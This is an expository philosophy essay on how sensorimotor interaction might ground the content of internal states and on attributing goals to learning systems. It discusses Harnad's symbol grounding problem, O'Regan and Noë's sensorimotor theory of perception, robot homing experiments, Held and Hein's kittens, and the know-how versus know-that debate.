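# Sensorimotor Grounding of Content and the Attribution of Goals to Learning Systems

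## Basic ideas of representation, content, grounding and goals

Sensorimotor grounding is the idea that an internal state of an animal or machine comes to be about something through its role in sensation, movement and feedback. The property of being about something is called intentionality. A belief can be about icebergs, for example, but an iceberg is not about anything (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987, *Intentionality*). Philosophers have never agreed on where intentionality comes from, and sensorimotor grounding is one answer to that old question.

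Whether a system literally knows or wants anything has become a more practical question with machines that learn. An engineer may say that a robot knows where its charger is and wants to get there, but either verb could be a figure of speech. Whether the robot knows anything depends on what its internal states represent, and whether it wants anything depends on whether it has a goal. A goal is an outcome that a whole system acts to bring about, and the system's actions succeed or fail according to whether they achieve it.

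### Representation, content and error

A representation is an internal state that stands for something and, by doing so, guides what the system does. What it stands for is its content, which determines when the representation is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* gives the example of a visual experience of a ripe strawberry as red, which is accurate. The same experience in front of a green strawberry under a red lamp would be a misrepresentation. Some contents work as commands instead of reports. The system can carry out a command or fail to, but a command is neither true nor false. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, calls the reporting kind of content indicative and the commanding kind imperative, and notes that some representations have both at once.

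Simple theories of content fail to account for error. Martínez shows this with a theory that nobody holds, on which a representation stands for whatever causes it. Suppose that a red wall in ordinary light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb produce the same state. On this theory, the content of the state is "red wall, or white wall in red light", so the state can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Something beyond causation has to make "red wall" the content, so that the state is wrong when the white wall produces it.

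Signposts and maps have derived content, which comes from the people who make and read them. A state with original content would have that content without any outside interpreter. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) illustrates derived content with a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state that one might gloss as "quarter here now". Sometimes a metal slug puts it into the same state, and the owners count that as a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as American quarters. The new owners want balboas, so accepting an American quarter now counts as a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

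Jerry Fodor and John Searle, among others, think that human minds differ from the drinks machine because there is a fact about what a person's thought means, however anyone interprets it. Dennett denies this and applies the same rules of interpretation to people as to the machine. That dispute continues, but we can ask without settling it whether a machine's state could have a content that does not change whenever its owners change their minds.

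### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked roughly this question about the artificial intelligence of the time, which relied on symbol systems. A symbol system combines and rearranges tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the tokens as standing for horses or chess pieces, and the interpretation may fit the whole system perfectly, but it has no effect on how the machine operates.

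Grounding is whatever connects a system's internal states to the world so that they have original content. The symbol grounding problem is how a system's symbols could get such content. Harnad illustrates it with a learner who has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where looking up one string of characters leads only to more characters. An adult who already speaks another language might just manage it. Codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts, helped by their own language and their knowledge of the world. A learner with no first language could never start, and Harnad argued that a pure symbol system is in the same position. Harnad adds that even the whole of Chinese literature would not help this learner, and *Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025) raises the same objection to language models.

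Defenders of symbol systems replied that the symbols only need to be connected to the world in the right way, through devices such as cameras. Harnad thought this underestimated the difficulty, since picking out horses from camera input is most of the problem. His proposed solution therefore starts with two sensory abilities, discrimination and identification. Discriminating means telling two inputs apart and judging how similar they are. A system can do this by keeping "iconic" representations, which are analog copies of the patterns that objects cast on its sensors, and laying one over another to compare them. Identifying means giving every horse the same name and not giving that name to mules. Icons are not enough for this, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. The system needs a filter that keeps only the features that distinguish horses from things it might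 confuse with them. Harnad calls the filter's output a categorical representation, and suggests that a neural network could learn it from examples, given feedback about the right name.

The elementary symbols are the names attached to such filters, and the other symbols are combinations of them. A system with grounded symbols for "horse" and "stripes" can use the formula "zebra = horse & stripes" to recognise the first zebra it encounters.

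Harnad held that meaning requires both a link to the senses and something like a grammar. An icon no more means its object than a camera image does, and a categorical representation is only a reliable response until its name can combine with other names into propositions. The definition of content above is less demanding, since a state could meet it without belonging to a language.

Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, doubts that a purely computational mind could ground its symbols at all. Such a mind computes either over symbols that were meaningful from the start or over meaningless ones. In the second case, none of its processes is yet about anything, and Müller thinks grounding requires a process that is. That requirement is questionable, because Harnad's filter forms as a learning procedure adjusts the strengths of connections, and it is hard to see why the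 adjusting must already be about horses. A related worry is harder to answer. The feedback about names comes from a teacher who already sorts horses from mules, and if the teacher's intentions decide what counts as an error, the network is in the same position as the drinks machine.

Harnad acknowledged that the proposal covers perception but leaves out motor skill, despite expecting motor skill to matter just as much. Philosophers who treat movement and feedback as central start from this omission.

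Psychologists use "grounding" in a different sense, for the idea that people represent a concept by re-activating states they were in when they experienced the thing. On this view, thinking of an apple partly revives the experience of its redness and crunch. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025) review research on this idea in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*. The idea concerns the form of human concepts, and does not by itself explain what makes a revived sensation of redness about apples.

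### A robot, a lamp and a charger

A simple example is a robot with two motorised wheels and one light sensor on its front, in a walled pen. A charger stands in one corner with a lamp above it. The robot sways as it drives, so the sensor samples the light slightly to the left, then slightly to the right. At first the robot moves at random. Whenever current flows into its battery, a counter adds a point, and a learning procedure makes the moves that led to the point more likely. After many trips, the robot drives to the charger from anywhere in the pen. An engineer who inspects the robot finds an internal state, L, that comes on when the light was stronger on the leftward sway. When L is on, the robot turns left.

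Real machines have come close to this. In 1948 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter began building wheeled "tortoises" that steered towards lights and returned to a hutch to recharge. IEEE Spectrum reports that each had a "brain" of two vacuum tubes, and that the best-known pair never learned from experience. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, used a robot 55 millimetres across, with a small neural network and a simulated battery that lasted about twenty seconds. Its charging area was a black patch of floor under a tower of lamps. No network learned during its run. The experimenters scored each network and bred new ones from the better scorers with small random changes, repeating this for 240 generations over ten days. The best network of the last generation brought the robot back to the charger when the battery was down to about a tenth. In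 a test with the lamps off, the robot spent its last eighteen steps driving in a circle.

What is L about? At least four answers fit: the light is stronger on the left, the lamp is on the left, the charger is on the left, or turning left will make it brighter. As long as the lamp hangs over the charger and nobody interferes, the four stand or fall together. They come apart when someone meddles. L is on in each of these cases:

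| What someone does | "Light is stronger on the left" | "Lamp is on the left" | "Charger is on the left" | "Turning left makes it brighter" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the lamp to the robot's left and leaves the charger on its right | correct | correct | wrong | correct |
| Switches off the lamp, which is on the right with the charger, and shines a torch from the left | correct | wrong | wrong | correct |
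| Leaves lamp and charger on the left, but cuts the lamp's power as the robot starts to turn | correct | correct | correct | wrong |

L is wired the same way in all three cases, so the wiring alone does not show which of them contain an error. A cautious engineer might make an even weaker claim, that L is only about the sensor's own reading. L would then be right in all three cases and almost nothing could make it wrong, which is the disjunction problem again in a milder form. Martínez requires theories of representation to allow for content about things in the outside world. For example, activity in a visual area of the brain should be able to stand for the colour of a cab, not just for activity in an earlier visual area. L might also have the imperative content "turn left".

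The builder wanted the robot to find the charger, which is a reason to read L's content as "charger". But content that rests on the builder's wishes is derived, and L came from learning rather than from the builder's design. Some philosophers consider that learning history a source of original content.

### Three kinds of learning

In supervised learning, someone supplies examples with the right answers. For the robot, that would mean collecting thousands of light readings and labelling each with the wheel command a good driver would have given. The training procedure compares the network's own command for each reading with the right answer and adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the difference. After enough rounds, the network gives sensible commands for readings that nobody labelled. Harnad's horse-namer learns this way. The training doesn't take into account where the robot ends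 up, so the network could be trained without being in the robot.

Learning by next-word prediction needs no labels, because the text contains the answers. A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how the network estimates the probability of every possible next token, and how the training procedure compares this estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the network slightly to make that token more probable in such a context. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists of numbers. Large language models are first trained this way, and developers usually then train them further by other methods. During prediction training, the network's predictions don't affect the text it receives next.

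In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical signal, called the reward, instead of being given the right answers. The rule by which it chooses actions from its inputs is its policy, and training changes the policy so that the system collects more reward over time. Reward often arrives late. For example, the robot in the pen may reach its charger because of a turn it made twenty moves earlier. Many methods handle this delay by estimating how much reward is still to come from each situation. Some also learn a world model, an internal structure that predicts how the environment responds to actions, and use it to compare courses of action in advance. The system also has to try actions that look poor, since some of them will turn out to be better. Because the robot learns by reinforcement, its actions change what it senses next and what it has the chance to learn.

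### What the robot is after

Engineers often describe the goal of such a robot as getting as much reward as possible. This describes the training adequately but leaves open what the trained robot is after. Reward is a number that changed the robot's connections during training, and the robot may have no internal state that represents it. The robot may be after light, with the charger happening to be where the light is, or it may be after charge and use the light as a guide. It may also be after reward itself, in which case it would take any chance to increase the reward count without charging. The robot's behaviour in training fits all of these possibilities, and it also fits the possibility that the robot is after nothing and turns towards brightness much as a stone rolls downhill.

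Floreano and Mondada scored their robots on speed and distance from the walls, and gave nothing for time spent on the charging area. A robot could have scored reasonably well by spinning in the open. Homing, or returning to the charging area, spread anyway because a recharged robot ran for longer and so scored more. Floreano and Mondada call homing a sub-goal that the robot created for itself. That description is stronger than the experiment can support, because it is disputed whether the robot returned *for the sake of* charge. But the result does show that training can produce a system that reliably brings about an outcome that is not part of the quantity driving the training.

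### Content without goals

This leaves two questions. The first is what makes an internal state such as L about one thing and not another, and whether sensing and moving can explain this. The second is what would make it true that a learning system has a goal, and how anyone could find out which goal it has.

What a system's states are about does not determine whether it has goals. Harnad's horse-namer could have a state that stands for horses, and could misrepresent a mule as a horse, without naming things for the sake of any outcome. Dennett and Haugeland describe an encyclopedia turned into a question-answering program, which has information about thousands of things but no goals except the derived one of answering correctly. Its content is also derived, so the example supports the point only for derived content. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have original content,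 but still think grounded states are probably not enough for agency.

Tracing content to action may not show that everything with contentful states has a goal. If a state gets its content from its use in action, only things that act have contentful states. Someone who holds this view might argue that they must also have goals, because acting seems to require one, but that requirement is doubtful. Walter's tortoise moved, and its movements changed what its photocell received, but showing that it moved for the sake of anything would take a further argument.

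Even in a system that has goals, the same content can serve opposite ones. Floreano and Mondada started their robot from four places at equal distances from the charger. With the battery nearly empty, it drove straight there, and with the battery full, it kept away. They also mapped the activity of one unit in the network across the pen, holding the network's internal feedback constant. The map varied with the robot's position and heading, but looked much the same whether the battery was full or low. During free driving, the unit also became more active as the battery ran down, so its activity reflected more than position and heading. But if the map represents where the charger is, it does so equally whether the robot is approaching the charger or avoiding it.

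## Content from how sensation changes with movement

Harnad's horse-namer receives images and never moves. The psychologist J. Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë gave movement a much larger role. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they argued that seeing is a way of exploring the world and depends on a grasp of how sensation changes as the perceiver or the object moves. A lawful change of this kind is called a sensorimotor contingency, and the theory is named after it.

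O'Regan and Noë mainly wanted to explain why seeing feels like something and why it feels different from hearing. They were not offering a theory of representation, and they denied that the brain builds a picture of the scene. But Parthemore, in *Putting Forward a Sensorimotor++ Account*, credits them and Harnad with the stronger claim that engaging with the world through sense and movement is partly what gives a mental state its content. If that is right, it should help determine the content of L, the charging robot's state, which was left open between light, lamp, charger and the effect of turning left.

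### Laws of the eye and laws of the object

The brain receives signals from the eyes, ears and skin, but nothing in a nerve impulse marks it as visual. O'Regan and Noë compare the brain to engineers who steer an underwater vessel by remote control after a sea monster has scrambled the cables. The engineers can still work out which lights on their control panel belong to the cameras and which levers drive the motors by pressing each lever and watching how the lights change.

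Some of the laws relating sensation to movement come from the sense organ. When an eye turns, the image slides across the retina. When the body moves forward, the image expands, and when the eye blinks, the image disappears. Blinking doesn't affect hearing, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. Other laws come from the objects. Turning a jug can make its handle disappear behind the jug and come back into view, which doesn't happen with a bottle that has no handle.

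The law relating movement to sensation is particularly simple for a straight line. If the eye moves along a very long line, every light-sensitive cell that was on the line stays on it, so the signal from the retina changes only when the eye moves off the line. This would hold even if someone had scrambled the optic nerve, so a brain could detect straightness without knowing where its light-sensitive cells are.

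The laws of optics apply to any camera on a moving arm, so being subject to them is not enough to make something a perceiver. O'Regan and Noë say a perceiver must also have mastery of these laws, which means being "tuned" to them and currently using them. Their example is a missile that homes in on an aeroplane. When the missile turns left, the image of the aeroplane moves right, and a working guidance system allows for this. A broken one receives the same images but doesn't use them properly. For visual awareness, a creature must also use its mastery in thinking and planning. This mastery is practical, since nobody can list all the distortions of a curved surface as the eye moves over it. Philosophers dispute whether such know-how can carry content.

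### A tilted plate

A round plate tilted 60 degrees away from a viewer across the room casts an oval image, half as tall as it is wide. An oval plate with those proportions, seen face-on, casts the same image, so the viewer can't tell the two apart from the outline at a single moment.

The viewer now rises, bringing the line of sight 30 degrees closer to face-on with the round plate. The height of the round plate's image increases to 87 per cent of its width. The same movement in front of the oval plate takes the viewer away from the face-on position, and the height of the oval's image falls to 43 per cent of its width. After another 30 degrees, the round plate's image is a circle, and the height of the oval's image is 25 per cent of its width.

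On O'Regan and Noë's account, someone who sees the tilted plate as round is exercising mastery of the first sequence, and the brain doesn't have to redraw the oval as a circle. Perceived shape is "the set of all potential distortions that the shape undergoes" when it or the viewer moves, and the brain can extract a few laws from this infinite set. People with normal sight hardly notice the distortions, but Helmholtz described a patient born blind with cataracts who, after gaining sight, was surprised by how much a round coin changed shape when it turned.

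This gives the theory an account of error, which the crude causal theory lacked. A state that prepares the viewer for the first sequence is correct about a round plate and wrong about an oval one, even when the two plates cast the same image.

Mastery brings back the problem of derived content. O'Regan and Noë say that mastery only makes sense relative to a system's purpose in its usual setting. If a funfair bought the missile's guidance system for a ride, the system would need scary lunges instead of smooth pursuit, and mastery would involve different laws. A missile's purpose comes from its owners, so if its mastery depends on that purpose, any content that rests on the mastery is derived, just as the drinks machine's was when it moved to Panama. Animals presumably have purposes that no owner gave them, but the laws of sensation and movement don't explain where those purposes come from.

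### Finding space by cancelling changes

The theory also has a mathematical form:

S = φ(M, E)

S is the list of all sensor readings, M is the list of motor commands, and E is the state of the environment. The sensorimotor law, φ, is the function that gives S from M and E, and it includes the effects of everything between them, such as optics, joints and nerves. A program that reads the sensors and controls the motors has access to S and M but not to E or φ, so it is not obvious that it could learn anything about space.

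At the end of the nineteenth century, Henri Poincaré suggested that space shows up in sensation through "compensable" changes, which are changes that one's own movement can cancel. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016) illustrates this with a red ball. If the ball moves a metre to one side, the image on the retina changes, but a viewer who walks a metre in the same direction gets the old image back. If the ball turned blue, walking would not undo the change.

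Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned this into a method for finding the dimensions of space. For very small movements, the change in sensation has two parts:

dS = (∂φ/∂M) dM + (∂φ/∂E) dE

The first part comes from the body's movement and the second from the environment's. Let m be the number of independent ways in which sensation can change when only the body moves, e the number when only the environment moves, and b the number when both do. A change that either side could produce counts once in m and once in e, but only once in b. The number of such shared changes is therefore

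d = m + e − b

which is the standard rule for the overlap of two linear spaces. Since the body can cancel exactly the changes that it could also have produced, d counts the compensable ones.

The rule works in a small example. An eye with many light cells slides along a rail, facing a lamp that slides along a parallel rail. Sensation depends only on how far along the rail the lamp is from the eye, so m, e and b are all 1, and d is also 1, which matches the single direction of movement. If the lamp's brightness can also vary, e and b rise to 2, but d is still 1 because sliding the eye can't cancel a change in brightness. If the eye also has a pupil, widening it can cancel a dimming of the lamp, so m, e, b and d are all 2. The rule therefore counts every change that the body can cancel, including changes that aren't spatial.

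*Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, a follow-up study by Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, simulated a rat's head with 80 light cells, two ears and eight whiskers, and scrambled their signals into 300 inputs. The 300 outputs that controlled the head, eyes, pupils and eyelids were also scrambled. The environment was nine light sources that changed only in position. The program found 14 independent changes when only the rat moved, 27 when only the lights moved (nine lights with three directions each), and 35 when both moved, so d was 14 + 27 − 35 = 6.

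Six is the number of independent ways a rigid object can move in three dimensions (three shifts and three turns), not the number of dimensions of space. A space of n dimensions allows n(n + 1)/2 such movements, so 6 corresponds to n = 3. The program also found motor commands that moved the whole head rigidly, but each mixed shifting with turning, and the program could not yet separate the two.

The count depends on the body as much as on space. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, simulated a head that could only rotate, with two rotating eyes and three lights on a sphere around it. The correct values were m = 9, e = 6 and b = 12, so d was 3, although the head was in the same three-dimensional space as the rat. If the head and lights could also have changed position, d would have been 6. The simple linear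 method of counting worked well for movements of up to a millionth of a degree but got steadily worse for larger ones, which makes it impractical for a real robot.

The environment must hold still while the program measures m. In the rat simulation, the experimenters arranged this. *Acquisition of a space representation by a naive agent from sensorimotor invariance* (Le Clec'H, Gas and O'Regan, 2016) proposed a check that the simulated creature can do for itself. It moves its foot and then moves it back exactly. If the old sensation doesn't return, something outside has changed, and the creature discards the trial. Another version of the creature learned nothing about space because it could not match sensations before and after a movement, and the learning procedure consists of finding such matches.

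### Edges, walls and arms

Roboticists have also used these regularities, mainly in simulation, to learn about things more specific than space. Laflaquière's *A Sensorimotor Perspective on Grounding the Semantic of Simple Visual Features* (2018) applied O'Regan and Noë's point about straight lines to a simulated sensor. The sensor had 25 randomly placed light cells, each with its own distorted response to light, and two motors that moved it sideways and up and down. It explored 2,000 small patches of shading, making 1,000 random movements on each. For every patch, the program worked out how many independent directions of movement changed the sensation. If there were none, the patch was uniform. If there was one, the patch was edge-like, because the sensor could move along the other direction without any change in sensation. If there were two, the patch was neither uniform nor edge-like. In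 the first experiment every patch was a smooth gradient, and the program correctly found the one direction of no change in each. This method classes edges of different colours as the same kind of thing because the same movements leave the sensation unchanged.

Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) simulated a robot arm with a retina at its tip and more joints than it needed, so many joint settings put the retina in the same place. In any given surroundings, these settings all produce the same sensation. The program used this to recover the range of positions and orientations that the retina could take in a plane.

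In *Grounding Perception*, Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018) simulated a robot with a single motor and a distance sensor, and a wall that moved now and then. The robot's program grouped together the sensations and motor states that tended to follow one another, and the groups matched the 15 positions of the wall. When the robot's sensations and motor state shifted from one group to another and no motor command could explain the shift, the program could treat the change as coming from outside. This worked only if the wall moved less often than the robot did. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2019) trained an agent only to predict its sensations, and it came to capture the spatial layout of its sensor's positions.

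Unlike Harnad's horse-namer, these models don't need a teacher. Laflaquière's program received no labels showing which patches had edges, so the experimenter's intentions don't determine which patches belong together. But the simulated sensor never used the edges it found, so its states aren't representations.

*Grounding Perception* also sets a stricter standard than O'Regan and Noë's. Laflaquière and colleagues say that a robot perceives only if it chooses its actions by their predicted outcomes. If sensory input drives its movements directly, they say, it reacts but does not perceive. They class robots controlled by artificially evolved networks, such as Floreano and Mondada's, as reacting, and the charging robot, which turns left whenever L is on, seems to belong with them. The charging robot could probably meet O'Regan and Noë's standard, though, because their missile has mastery as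 long as it handles the changes in its input properly.

### Held and Hein's kittens

In a famous experiment published in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark and put each pair into a lit drum with striped walls for about three hours a day. One kitten walked around the drum in a harness attached to a pivoting bar. The other rode in a gondola at the far end of the bar, which moved it as the first kitten moved. Both saw much the same stripes, but only the walking kitten changed its view by its own steps.

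The walkers learned to stretch out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, and to blink when something came at their face. The riders did neither, though their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects. On a "visual cliff", where a sheet of glass covers a shallow drop on one side and a deep one on the other, the walkers stepped down on the shallow side, while the riders chose a side more or less at random. After two days of running freely in a lit room, the riders behaved normally.

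Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, goes beyond the experiment's results in concluding that cats have to act in order to recognise edges. The riders failed only tests of how they acted on what they saw, so a rider may have seen the deep drop and not known what it meant for its paws. Their quick recovery fits this reading, although it could also mean that kittens learn to see very fast once they can walk. O'Regan and Noë could reply that knowing what a drop means for one's paws is part of seeing it as a drop. But then the experiment doesn't support their theory over its rivals, because reading the result that way requires already accepting the theory.

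The riders could also move their eyes, so they had plenty of practice with how eye movements change what is seen, but they lacked practice with how a scene changes as one walks through it. Free movement is not enough for normal vision either. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* cites a 1970 experiment by Blakemore and Cooper, in which kittens raised among vertical stripes were blind to movements of horizontal objects.

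### Perceivers who cannot move

People with paralysed eyes can still see, which seems to count against a theory on which seeing is a kind of exploring. But when they try to look to one side, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) reports, the whole scene seems to jump in that direction. Helmholtz explained this by saying that the visual system relies on the command sent to the eye. If the eye had turned as commanded, the image of a stationary scene would have slid across the retina. Because the image stays still, the scene appears to have moved with the eye.

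This result supports half of the theory. It shows that the law connecting eye movements with the image affects what a person sees even when the eye is still, but not that the person needs the law to see the scene at all. Brief flashes are another difficulty for the theory. Simon Thorpe and colleagues found in 1996 that people can usually tell whether a photograph contains an animal after seeing it for a fiftieth of a second, too short a time for the eye to move.

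O'Regan and Noë's first condition for vision is that the animal "must be exploring the environment". Taken strictly, this would mean that viewers of the flashed photographs did not see them. An example they borrow from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay suggests a looser reading. Someone who holds a bottle without moving soon gets very little sensation from it but still feels a bottle. MacKay proposed that the brain is tuned to what would happen if the hand moved: smooth glass if it slid a little, a narrower neck further up, a rough label further down. If that is enough for feeling a bottle, perception requires mastery of the laws but not movement at the time.

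This reply seems right, but it makes the explanation depend mostly on a brain state that prepares the perceiver for some changes and not others. Such a state looks a lot like a representation, even if it is nothing like a picture.

A creature that had never moved would be a harder case. In the counting rule, its m would be 0 and b would equal e, so d would also be 0. It could cancel nothing, so it could not discover space by Poincaré's method. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* allows that a creature with advance knowledge of space might manage without acting. Evolution could perhaps supply such knowledge. Defenders of George Berkeley made a similar argument. Berkeley had claimed in 1709 that sight conveys distance only through its connection with touch and movement, and critics pointed to newborn animals that immediately act correctly on what they see. His defenders replied that the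 connection might be inborn in those animals and would still be what gives their vision its depth.

### Acquiring a state and being about something

The inborn version of the theory separates two claims that the kitten and robot examples combine. The first is that creatures acquire perception by moving. The second is that their mastery of the laws makes a perceptual state be about a plate or a drop. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, just as a child may learn the word "tiger" from a picture book even though the word isn't about the book. The philosopher Susan Hurley called the view that movement merely changes the input to perception the "Input-Output Picture". On that view, movement is no part of what makes a perceptual state about something.

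O'Regan and Noë argue that perceivers always use the laws, not just while learning them. With new glasses, the world seems to distort for a while whenever the head moves, because the eyes' movements no longer have their usual effects. Pak describes a similar case in adult bees, which Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues flew down a corridor with vertical markers on both walls. Changing the spacing of the markers moved the bees closer to one wall or the other, and further tests ruled out a response to contrast, so the bees were steering by how the edges moved past them. These cases show that the laws matter to mature perceivers, but they are compatible with Hurley's view, since a state could depend on the laws without being about whatever obeys them.

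The plate is better evidence for the second claim. The state for "round plate" differs from the state for "oval plate" in the changes it prepares the viewer for, and these changes also determine when each state is mistaken. This is true however the viewer acquired the states, so the objection about acquisition does not apply.

But the laws only partly determine content. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* describes an agent in a world made only of sounds. The agent develops the same construct of a shift that other agents develop for movement in space, except that its shifts are in pitch. The regularities are the same, so on the laws alone, the agent's state is no more about pitch than about place. One could say that both agents represent a bare pattern of shifts. That would be a real content, but a less specific one than "the ball has moved to the left". A good virtual reality headset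 raises the same problem. If it reproduced every change in sensation that a round plate would produce, the wearer's state would fit the laws perfectly, and there would be no reason, on this theory, to call it a mistake. The content would be "round plate, or perfect imitation of one". This is the disjunction problem again, though the disjunction is far smaller than before.

Of the four candidates for what L means, the laws best support "turning left will make it brighter". They can't tie L to the lamp, because the law relevant to L also holds for a torch. A robot with a wider range of skills could have states that distinguish the two. Brightness climbs more steeply on the way to a nearby lamp than on the way to a distant torch, and if the robot handled them differently, its states could misrepresent one as the other. For a state to be about the charger, the robot's mastery would have to include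 what happens on arrival, when current flows into the battery.

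## Whether practical, implicit knowledge can ground content

On O'Regan and Noë's account, perceivers master the laws that connect movement with sensation but could not write those laws down. *Action in Perception* (Noë, 2004) makes this mastery the source of content. On this view, sensation presents the world as being a particular way only when the perceiver has, and uses, implicit practical knowledge of how movement changes stimulation. *Knowing How to Possibly Act* (Hickerson, 2007) summarizes this requirement as having sensations and knowing what to do with them. *Précis of Action in Perception* (Noë, 2006) gives the example of a blind person tapping their way around a cluttered space. Each tap produces only a pressure in the hand, and the person perceives the space by probing it skilfully over time.

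If Noë is right, practical knowledge grounds the content of perception. Whether it can do so depends on what kind of knowledge it is.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that, which is knowledge of a fact, from knowing how, which shows itself in doing something well. People can find out how to prune trees, just as they can find out that the Romans had a camp in a certain place. But *Knowing what?* (Hutto, 2005) quotes Ryle's observation that nobody ever believes *how*. One can also ask for someone's grounds for thinking that the Romans camped there, but not for the grounds of someone's skill at cards.

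Ryle was attacking the view, now called intellectualism, that intelligent action always applies known facts. Suppose a card player plays well by following the rule "lead from your longest suit". The player still has to apply the rule at the right moment, and people can apply rules stupidly. If applying this rule well required knowing a second rule, the player would have to apply that one well too, and so on without end. So at some point the player must know how to apply a rule without relying on knowledge of another.

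Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001. On their view, knowing how to swim is knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim, and grasping this fact in a practical manner. Robertson and Hutto (2023) explain in *Against intellectualism about skill* that Stanley and Williamson answer the regress by holding that such knowledge can guide action automatically, so the swimmer never has to consult it. Noë sides with Ryle. Pepper, in *The Phenomenology of Sensorimotor Understanding*, quotes Noë on a pianist who has lost an arm. Noë says the pianist still knows many facts about playing but lost the know-how along with the arm.

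### The dilemma

So the knowledge in Noë's claim ought to be an ability, yet O'Regan and Noë often describe it as knowledge of facts. In one of Hutto's examples, they write that the feeling of seeing a stationary object consists in the knowledge *that* the object would shift one way on the retina if the eyes moved left. When Hutto rewrote the sentence with "knowing how", it implied that seeing a stationary object takes skill at shifting images across one's retina, which is not believable. Hickerson found that Noë also appeals to knowledge of facts in explaining why a tomato looks whole when only its front is in view. Noë's explanation is partly that the perceiver knows *that* movement governs what comes into view.

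The slide is hard to avoid, because Noë needs something from each kind of knowledge. Knowledge that the image would shift left concerns something that may or may not be so, which would give perception a way to be right or wrong. An ability seems to presuppose no content, which would let it explain where content comes from. The conflict can be put as four premises, in which a state's correctness conditions are whatever has to be so for the state to be correct:

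1. Sensation gets its content from the perceiver's practical knowledge of how movement changes stimulation.
2. This knowledge either represents how sensation would change or is only a bodily ability.
3. If it represents how sensation would change, it already has content, so it cannot be where content comes from.
4. If it is only a bodily ability, it has no correctness conditions, so it cannot give sensation any.

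Premises 2, 3 and 4 together imply that premise 1 is false. Premise 3 does allow that knowledge that already has simple content, about how an image would stretch or shrink, might explain richer content such as "round plate". But the simple content would still need a source.

### Skill without representation

Silverman (2017), in *Bodily skill and internal representation in sensorimotor perception*, finds both options of premise 2 in existing versions of the theory. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, identifies sensorimotor knowledge with a model in the brain that predicts the sensory effects of possible movements. Silverman prefers to identify it with bodily skill. Representations in the brain may help someone see, just as they may help someone ride a bicycle, but neither seeing nor cycling consists of them.

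One difficulty with this reading is that knowing how is knowing how to *do* something, and "the back of the tomato would come into view" is not something anyone does. Silverman therefore defines the skill as the ability to act in a way that is sensitive to whichever laws of sensation and movement currently hold. Many other abilities, such as catching a ball, depend on this skill. A system can also use it while doing nothing. O'Regan and Noë's missile makes no corrections while the aeroplane is in the centre of its sensor, but it is still using its sensitivity because it would turn if the aeroplane drifted. A missile that flies straight whatever its sensor receives also makes no corrections, but it has no such sensitivity to use. Silverman suggests that someone who merely looks at a tomato is, like the first missile, already using the skills involved in turning it round.

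Pepper's main objection to Noë also applies here. Patients with classical locked-in syndrome can blink and move their eyes a little up and down, but are otherwise paralysed. They still see well, and one describes his vision as "normal, if not enhanced". By the standard Noë applies to the pianist, they no longer know how to look left, because they cannot do it. Yet things on the left still look to them as if they are on the left. Comparing the patients to a skier, who still knows how to ski in summer, does not answer the objection, because the skier lacks only snow, while the patients, like the pianist, have lost something in their own bodies.

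Pepper borrows Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that a skill can produce a way of seeing that outlasts it. This fits the patients' cases. But what remains after an ability is lost is not that ability, and a lasting state that prepares someone for how things would look is close to what Seth describes.

Silverman uses skill to explain what perceiving is and what it is like, but does not claim that skill supplies content. He thinks nobody has yet shown how a physical state comes to have truth conditions. A tree's rings, for example, vary with its age but are not true or false. He escapes the dilemma by giving up premise 1 as a claim about content.

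This view makes error hard to describe. Suppose a viewer mistakes an oval plate, seen face-on, for a tilted round one. The laws that currently hold are those of the oval plate, and the viewer is not sensitive to them. By Silverman's definition the viewer lacks a piece of knowledge, but lacking knowledge of an oval plate is different from seeing it as round. One could say that the viewer is using a skill for round plates, but would then have to explain what makes it one. Silverman allows that adult humans also know, very implicitly, *that* certain laws apply, and show this by noticing when an object does not change as expected. That would explain the viewer's error, but it reintroduces knowledge of facts.

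### Facts in place of knowledge

Hickerson suggests that perception could have this content without the perceiver's knowledge. To perceive a whole tomato, it might be enough that the perceiver senses certain things now and would sense others from other positions, even if the perceiver knows nothing about those positions. Hickerson calls this the "Husserlian" view, after the philosopher Edmund Husserl, and thinks Noë never shows that perception needs more.

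Hickerson objects that a child learns how sensation follows movement by moving about and perceiving, so the child's first perceptions must come before this know-how. Noë could answer that a child who lacks the know-how has sensations but does not yet perceive. Calling those first experiences perceptions assumes what Noë denies, so Hickerson needs independent evidence that they have content.

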